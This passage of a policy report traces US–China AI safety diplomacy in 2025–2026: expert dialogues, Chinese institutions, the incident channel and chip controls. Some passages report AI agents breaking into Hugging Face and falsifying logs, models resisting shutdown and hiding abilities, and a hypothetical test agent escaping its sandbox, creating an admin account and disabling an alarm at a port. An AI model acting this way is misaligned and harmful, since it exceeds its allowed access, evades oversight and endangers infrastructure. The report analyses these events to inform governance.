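Its visible work since then has been mostly meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference. A year later it held a closed-door discussion there for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain and the US and science officials from foreign embassies. According to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), Yao presented his team's work on automated testing and argued that "reproducible evaluations" build trust. Participants discussed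 recognising one another's standards, but the account mentions no plan to test a model together.

### Who the Chinese participants are

Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build CnAISDA: Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Yi Zeng. All four signed the Beijing red lines 11 months before CnAISDA launched. The table also includes two people whom CnAISDA lists among its leaders and who joined IDAIS only after the launch.

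| Person | Part in the dialogues | Route to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | Co-founded IDAIS in 2023 | Scientific standing; received a public letter of praise from Xi |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | Signed the Beijing red lines | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Fu Ying, Tsinghua | Helped start the Brookings talks in 2019; signed the red lines | Former vice foreign minister |
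| Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Signed the red lines | Sits on a national committee on AI governance |
| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Attended IDAIS in Shanghai in July 2025 | Chairs a national working group on AI safety standards |
| Wei Kai, CAICT | Signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai | Works in an industry ministry institute; vice-chair of Zhou's group |

Tsinghua is the centre of this network, and CnAISDA uses its address and telephone number. Chinese leaders often take advice from academics, and Tsinghua has three institutes that can supply it. Fu's Center for International Security and Strategy runs the talks with Brookings, Xue's institute advises on AI rules, and Yao's does technical research. University presidents are generally party officials, so these institutes can reach decision-makers but cannot stray far from national priorities. Because the institutes are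 all at Tsinghua, a foreigner who attends three dialogues may be hearing from the same small group of colleagues.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has a more formal route to influence. Its director, Zhou, chairs the AI safety group of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the vice-chairs include people from a police research institute and the national cyber emergency team. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results. Zhou had discussed verification with foreign scientists eight months earlier.

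The US put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List in March 2025, which restricts American trade with the academy and technology transfers to it. The listing may well discourage Americans from attending the academy's events, though it does not forbid conversation. Zeng directs a separate body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which serves the city and appears to test Chinese models.

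Concordia AI, a social enterprise rather than a state body, works as an intermediary. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, its founder, Brian Tse, recommended the Beijing red lines and proposed a worldwide network to test for early signs of danger. To show that China could take part, he said that one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories there were already testing models. In China, Concordia AI helped Shanghai AI Laboratory write its framework of red and yellow lines. It also publishes much of what English speakers read about Chinese AI safety policy. Its reporting is detailed, but it exists to promote cooperation, which gives it a reason to notice encouraging news.

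### Company pledges and national standards

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined in Paris in 2025.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments that closely resembled the Seoul text. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, organized them. CnAISDA relaunched these pledges in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign again. Singer and colleagues found that year that the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had not fulfilled them, and that compliance among other signatories was also patchy.

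These pledges are the clearest case of a foreign safety policy reappearing in China, but the model came from an official summit and companies' existing practice, not from IDAIS. Shanghai AI Laboratory also used testing software from Britain's institute, which is available to anyone, including those who don't attend a dialogue.

TC260 has meanwhile updated its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Xu, the 2025 edition, Framework 2.0, classified risks and suggested countermeasures for each stage of a system's life. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes a passage from the September 2026 edition, Framework 3.0, in which TC260 describes AI as already showing a trend towards recursive self-improvement and asks whether its development could escape human control. Framework 3.0 also covers reports of models that resist shutdown, hide their abilities in tests or break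 out of containment. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. It chose the passages to make China look cooperative, but they still show a Chinese standards body describing the dangers that IDAIS had discussed in Shanghai.

TC260's 2026 work plan was more conventional. Its six priorities for standards include AI agents, chatbots that imitate people, and data protection, but none explicitly mentions loss of control or biological weapons.

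China imposes binding rules on companies when its leaders consider a danger urgent. Its 2023 rules on generative AI required safety assessments, mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of the systems' answers. In April 2026, ten government bodies finalised measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. China has regulated frontier risks more lightly. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law imposed no new duties, and a guideline on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

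### The action plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest international project on AI has a different emphasis. In July 2025, days after the Trump administration published a plan to win the AI race with little regulation, Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference that AI's development must be weighed against its security risks (Dawn, *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, 2025). The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals, though Concordia AI found it unclear how anyone would carry them out. The plan also stressed helping poorer countries build and use AI.

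Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same event. The proposal stayed vague for months, but on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be headquartered. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories.

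The next day Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called it a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organisation's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Neither Xinhua report mentions a budget, a date for starting work or any power to inspect developers or test models. As described, it falls well short of the inspectorate that red-line campaigners want.

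It offers help with building AI capacity, which many governments want. Before the UN's AI meeting in Geneva that month, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank such help first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese organisation that promised to restrict powerful models would probably have attracted fewer members.

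Xiao notes that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's reply to Pax Silica, an American-led group that secures supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. But countries are not neatly split between the two. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

### Did foreign contacts help China's safety experts?

One interpretation is that a small group of Chinese scientists and former officials used its foreign contacts to gain influence at home. The other is that Beijing adopted the language of safety to gain diplomatic standing, but still put development first.

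The document that CnAISDA shared at its launch supports the first reading. Its Chinese text calls for the means to stem the "distribution and operation" of dangerous models (分发和运营), which is almost exactly what the IDAIS scientists had asked for in Beijing. The English version also calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds", a central idea of the Venice statement. The Chinese version mentions early warning but not thresholds. The launch document partly supports Zhang Ya-Qin's claim that China used IDAIS statements as a reference for its policies, but it comes from an association and is not government policy.

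France and India announced their own institutes a few weeks before CnAISDA, and neither discussed AI that people might be unable to control. If Beijing had only wanted to join the network, it could have copied them. CnAISDA's attention to catastrophic risk more likely came from its founders, who had been discussing it with foreign colleagues for years.

But these founders were concerned about AI risks before IDAIS first met in October 2023, so the dialogues did not convert them. Fu helped write principles for controllable AI in 2019. In 2021 a government advisory committee under Xue called for AI to remain always under human control. Zeng signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. In July 2026 Xi used nearly the same words as Xue's committee when he urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", so Chinese experts plausibly shaped the leadership's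 language. But IDAIS cannot have introduced the phrase, because it was in a Chinese document two years before IDAIS existed.

The dialogues could give their Chinese participants a text with famous foreign names on it and practice in representing China on AI safety. They were the obvious candidates when the government needed someone to represent it. Ten jurisdictions had launched AI safety institutes by February 2025, so China would probably have created some counterpart even without the dialogues, but it might have paid less attention to catastrophic risk.

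The second reading better explains why CnAISDA started with only an English-language website and no staff. A government that urgently wanted to control frontier AI would hardly have given it so little. Singer and colleagues believe the founders are sincere, but they attribute the party's support largely to its wish to take part in global discussions. Fu's article on the launch ended by defending open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, a position that suits China's developers. She may well believe it, but it didn't require her to choose between safety and Chinese industry.

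The association's name is weaker evidence. Singer and colleagues observe that "safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese one, as if the names were meant for different audiences. But Tsinghua's English report on the launch also put "development" first, so the difference may just be inconsistent translation.

In his 2026 Shanghai speech, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and devoted one of four main themes to safety. His demand for monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeated what the Politburo had endorsed in April 2025, so it was not meant only for foreign guests. But the speech also served China's diplomacy. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) presents it as a challenge to American dominance, and DigiChina's *Forum* describes the Shanghai conference as a venue for Beijing to pitch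 another model of AI development.

According to Xiao, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai both stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment when they spoke publicly about AGI. Liang's statements would be more convincing if DeepSeek had renewed its safety pledge. Concordia AI reported in September and October 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. It also reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks.

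The dialogues may have prepared people to take these dangers seriously, but events had also made the dangers harder to ignore. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and Tse told Sixth Tone that Chinese experts worried about threats outpacing defences. TC260 published its new framework shortly before Xi was due to meet Trump, so diplomacy may also have affected the timing.

The two readings lead to different predictions about what Beijing will do when safety requires sacrifices. If the safety experts have real influence, China should at some point require developers to test their strongest models for dangerous abilities and delay those that fail. If Beijing mainly wants standing, it will keep such measures voluntary while keeping rules on political content mandatory. The record up to autumn 2026 fits the second prediction better, although American rules on frontier models were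 largely voluntary too.

That September, Xiao, who has helped run the Brookings talks for years, described an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities know most about frontier risks but governments have the power to act on them. CnAISDA had given China's experts a public role, but Xiao, one of the best-connected of them, still saw this gap 19 months after CnAISDA's launch.

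## The government talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks. The newsletter Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still considered it a success, because relations were so tense that nobody could take a calm discussion for granted.

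The two governments sent different kinds of delegations. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's, although the ministry's arms control department normally handles international AI negotiations. Officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office also came. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior specialists in technology and security. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, much as it had seen climate talks, while Washington wanted an expert discussion of AI's risks.

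The agendas fit this interpretation. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted rules to be made mainly at the United Nations. The Americans did not take up that idea and avoided the words "rules" and "standards". Both sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs some kind of global governance, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

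Both governments said they wanted to continue, but no second round followed for two years, and neither seems to have explained why in public. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Trump's government showed little interest in AI safety talks after he returned to office and dealt with China mostly about chips and computing power. That explains part of the delay, but not why there was no second round in Biden's last eight months. The coming American election is one plausible reason, since Beijing could not know whether the next president would honour an agreement. Another is that the two sides wanted to discuss different things. Geopolitechs had noted the same split among experts, with Americans asking whether China took catastrophic risks seriously and Chinese asking about export controls and their country's right to develop AI.

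### Beijing, May 2026: an agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, so the American account of the agreement came from interviews.

Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it "a little hard" to agree on them with a competitor. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He also mentioned the jump in ability that had come with Anthropic's Mythos. Keeping models from non-state actors suited a government that believed it was ahead, because it put no limit on what American companies could build. Before the summit,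 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at something wider, saying he wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off".

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Beijing never confirmed that timetable, and the two sides missed it by about ten weeks. On 7 September, when journalists asked about reports that AI talks would take place in the coming weeks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in contact about AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

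### September 2026: trade negotiators take over

The first exchange took place in New York later that month, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The leaders of the two trade teams, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, also led the AI talks, according to CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The agenda of the meetings also included tariffs, a board of trade and an investment board.

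Diplomats and security officials ran the talks in Geneva, while Bessent and He, who are responsible for economic policy, ran those in New York. The two already met regularly and had direct access to their presidents, which is an advantage. But neither is a specialist in AI, and problems in the trade talks could disrupt an AI dialogue held within them.

Neither government published what the two men said about AI. People involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that both countries planned to take up specific problems in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, "What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?").

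Xi then visited Washington, and the summit produced the two best-known results of the year's talks, a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (quoted by AFP in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

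The texts match almost phrase for phrase, so officials probably negotiated the wording. The main difference is the name of the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry still wrote "AI". This seems harmless as long as the Trump administration treats the two terms as synonyms. But outside the administration, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the system involved was not a superintelligence.

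Neither text defines an incident. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, a separate result according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Two days after the summit, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman answered that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva.

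### Shenzhen: an understanding that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. He described the understanding in several ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

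These rules differ: the first would require a person to take part even when software decides which truck carries spare parts, while the last would let a general start an operation and leave machines to choose every target after that. In the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the whole operation. Bessent did not say, nor did he explain what makes an operation "major".

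VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. In his published remarks, Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua. He had said much the same to an international audience in Shanghai that July. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The account did not mention limits on weapons.

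At APEC, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good". Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These remarks can be reconciled, because a deal between two countries is not global regulation. But Trump did not mention the military rule that Bessent had announced in any of these remarks.

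The gap between Bessent's account and the Chinese one has at least two possible explanations. Xi may have accepted a rule on military AI in private but preferred not to publish it, or he may have spoken of human control in general and Bessent applied it to war. China accepted a written sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, so it does not refuse such commitments on principle, and its silence this time is more noticeable as a result. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

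The White House published its own account of the 2024 statement, which was narrow. The 2026 understanding is much broader, but so far the only source for it is one official's television interview. It also hasn't visibly changed military plans. In September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command is compatible with Bessent's narrowest version of the understanding, since a person can order an operation that autonomous drones then carry out.

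Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless the limits are clear, commanders under pressure could come to depend on the AI's recommendations. He also complained that nobody had worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war. Experts in the unofficial talks had been playing through such scenarios for years, but mostly in private.

### The round due in November, and Miami

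In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the next dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and hoped the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

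There seems to be no public confirmation that this round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting on 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism, but it gave no source for the date. On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as set for that month. The caption accompanied Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026, "What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), which proposed that the two governments turn to what developers must do before releasing a system.

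The silence may mean little. 27 November was a Friday, and officials may have needed longer to agree on what to say about AI. The governments may also count Shenzhen as the November exchange, since VOA had reported that the round would take place around or during the APEC summit. Chinese officials can announce such meetings quickly, though. A new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23–24 November, and the commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

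Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a first conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow.

The presidents' next meeting should be at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In July, sources told the South China Morning Post that Washington saw the summit largely as a backdrop for that meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). In Shenzhen, the two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, which could include AI. Neither government has published an AI agenda for Miami.

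### How an incident channel would have to work

The channel is the most concrete measure the two governments have agreed on, though they have not said how it will operate. It would mainly help prevent either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by AFP, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government had a clear way to assure the other that it was not attacking.

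A government can report only what it knows, so each country first needs to make its companies report serious incidents to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would have to do this before the channel could work. Companies should have to report a reasonable suspicion and correct it later, rather than wait until they are sure. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to identify its own agents as the probable intruders, and if companies had to report only once they were sure, no report would have gone through the channel in that time.

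The governments would also need to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning than Chan's, under which most messages would arrive after the damage. But it would also produce more messages, and officials might soon ignore the channel if they received one about every minor intrusion.

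Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that people carry out with AI. A government can respond to an accident by identifying the company and explaining what happened. If criminals carried out an attack, it may be able to say only that it was not responsible, which its rival may doubt after hearing the same denial from governments about their hackers.

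Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff answer the calls, working either in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators. CnAISDA would be an obvious candidate in China, though it began without staff of its own. Sisson adds that an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly. Technical staff could therefore handle ordinary cases, as long as they had the authority to contact a senior official at any hour.

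Yuyuan Tantian's article also calls for deadlines, rules on what to share and consequences for a government that fails to report. Penalties are harder to write than deadlines, because no court has authority over the two countries, and a government that expects to be punished for reporting late may decide not to report at all.

### An agent in a Chinese port

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's ability to find security flaws in cargo software. The agent is meant to work on a copy, but it finds a live connection to the software's supplier, and at 9 p.m. on a Saturday, Beijing time, it logs into the system that schedules cranes at a Chinese port. It creates an administrator account and switches off an alarm, though the cranes keep working.

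From the port, this looks like preparation for sabotage. The traffic comes from American servers, the intruder has chosen essential infrastructure, and it is hiding its tracks. The company notices at eleven that the agent has left its test environment and stops it twenty minutes later. Under a duty to report suspicions, the company alerts the American contact by midnight.

The first message to Beijing should be short. It would give the port's name, when the intrusion began, the internet addresses and account the agent used, and when the company stopped it. It would state that nobody had ordered the agent to enter the port, and promise more details by morning. It should also mark what is still uncertain. VOA, citing Reuters, says that agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so the company's own records might be wrong.

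Chinese engineers could compare the addresses and times with the port's logs and remove the account. If everything matched, they would know that the Americans had described the intrusion correctly, but not whether it was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The message would be somewhat more credible if it arrived before Beijing asked and revealed ways into the system that Chinese engineers had not found. A spy would usually keep those secret, though a careful one might reveal some and hide others.

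The same problem came up when experts meeting in Thailand role-played an incident involving a faulty weapon, and they relied on openness about testing to solve it. If American officials had already told their Chinese counterparts how companies isolate such tests, the Chinese officials could more easily accept the claim that one had failed. Exchanging testing practices, as Bessent described, would therefore also make the channel more useful.

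The company could leave out the model's weights, its instructions and most details of the test, since none of these would help the port. The flaw in the supplier's software is harder to keep secret. The Chinese need to know about it to protect the port, but American ports may use the same software, and telling Beijing would show a rival how to get into them. One solution would be to tell the supplier first, have it prepare a repair for every customer, and meanwhile advise the port to disconnect from the supplier. Beijing might likewise want to acknowledge the message without revealing how the port detects intruders. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

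Whether the message is sent depends on the threshold. The agent did no serious physical or economic harm, so a rule based on harm would leave Beijing to discover the intrusion and draw its own conclusions. A rule based on unauthorised access would require a message in this case if it covered any system that runs an essential service, but it would not require one each time an agent got into an online shop.

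The same rules would work less well for Chinese models, because anyone can download many of the leading ones and run them anywhere. If an agent built on one of these models entered an American hospital's network, the model's Chinese developer might not know. For such cases, the duty to report would also have to cover the companies that rent out the servers.

Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Australia and the US are allies, so the breach presumably carried much less risk of retaliation than a similar one in China would have.

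### Did unofficial ideas reach the governments?

The best evidence on the Chinese side comes from expert proposals published in the week of Trump's visit in May and collected by AI Safety in China. On 12 May, the day before he arrived, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned that a country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, including technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel scenario exercises, work on shared terms, and "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". Her proposals are close to what the governments announced in September, and she had spent years in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks.

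Her colleague Sun Chenghao called for the two countries to set mutually acceptable red lines and assess cross-border risks, such as loss of control over AI agents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. She said the exchange had to be mutual, because China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written. It also had to stick to high-risk problems, not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI or open-source models, and leave room for poorer countries.

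An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, cited the International AI Safety Report on the speed of AI progress and used Mythos as an example. So the report had at least reached people who advise on foreign policy.

The table sets the main official items beside earlier proposals by experts.

| Official item | Earlier proposal | What else could explain it |
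|---|---|---|
| A new government dialogue, May 2026 | Zhao Hai, a Chinese scholar, asked at Davos in January for official talks to resume | The Geneva talks were a precedent, and new models had alarmed officials |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors, May 2026 | The IDAIS scientists warned of attacks by such groups in London in April | Bessent pointed to the jump in ability that came with Mythos |
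| The incident channel, September 2026 | Xiao and Cai proposed similar mechanisms in May | AI agents attacked real organisations from July on, and hotlines are an old idea |
| Exchange of testing practices, planned for November 2026 | Xiao proposed it in May, and Siddiqui and colleagues in 2025 | Both countries already had bodies that test models |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | The Brookings–Tsinghua experts had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons by April 2024 | The presidents had already made their own nuclear statement |

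The experts came first in every row, which is consistent with their having influenced the governments but doesn't prove it. So many people have proposed so many measures that almost any official agreement would match an earlier proposal. The Chinese experts may also have known what their ministries were preparing and written in support of it. AI Safety in China says that such views help shape the domestic debate, which is plausible, but it doesn't claim that any of these proposals led to an official decision.

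Yuyuan Tantian comes closer to showing a direct link. For its article on the November agenda, it spoke to a core participant in the unofficial talks and to people involved in the Chinese negotiations, so Chinese state media considered these experts worth consulting about official business. The first two agenda items in the article, a shared grading of risks and rules for reporting incidents, resemble work that experts had been doing for years. But the article does not identify who made which suggestion, and anyone designing a channel for reporting incidents would soon notice that it needed a definition of an incident.

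On the American side, Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel in the meetings just before the September summit. The available accounts do not mention an expert who gave him the idea. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, so he was at least in contact with people who run unofficial talks. But a more obvious reason for him to act was that American agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Australian portal by September.

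The governments' choices among Xiao's proposals also suggest that events influenced them more than advice did. They promised the incident channel within months of the first widely known attack by AI agents, and Bessent planned an exchange on testing. They have not publicly taken up Xiao's proposals for scenario exercises and shared terms, the two areas where the unofficial dialogues have the most experience.

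## Obstacles to lasting cooperation

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi promised in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. The department wrote the rules at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, therefore also runs a department that ordered the new restrictions. Both governments worry about AI's dangers, but each also worries about falling behind the other, and most of the obstacles to cooperation follow from that.

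### Chip controls

Earlier American controls mainly covered chips shipped to China, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure. That is roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, far fewer than it takes to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't stay below the limit by spreading work over several sites.

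Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide from the law firm Katten, points out that the rule requires licences and does not ban sales, so its effect depends on how often Washington grants them.

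Chinese developers have a lot to lose. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

Controls like these can damage a safety dialogue by giving Chinese officials reason to suspect that any proposal to monitor or limit computing power is another attempt to hold back their industry. They also endanger the trade truce on which the dialogue now depends. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. The day after the rule came out, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, according to *China warns US of retaliation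 over new AI chip restrictions* in The Straits Times. The truce expires in January 2027, and the officials who must renew it also run the AI talks.

The timing of the rule may have had little to do with the talks. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, attributes the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Associated Press reports that Huang left after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive (*Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). If Doshi is right, a scandal at one company was enough to put the dialogue at risk.

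Supporters of dialogue want to keep chips off its agenda. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that safety talks should not be used to bargain over export controls or to serve the same purpose by other means. They can cite Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter controls but says that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

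Beijing's conduct in November partly supports him. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi still gave Trump a rare airport welcome two days after the rule came out. But outsiders can't tell whether the rule delayed the round of AI talks due that month.

### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, to make a small one nearly as good as a large one. American companies complain that Chinese rivals distill their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese labs had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. The White House took up the complaint in a memo in April.

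On 8 September the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, published a joint advisory with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. According to MeriTalk, the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since late 2024. They called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' AI development, as quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table".

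China's commerce ministry answered that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also claimed that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models" (ITPro, *What is AI distillation?*).

The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not excuse using thousands of false accounts to get round a company's restrictions. Anthropic's figures, however, come from the company that says it was the victim. According to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies said only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing gave the orders.

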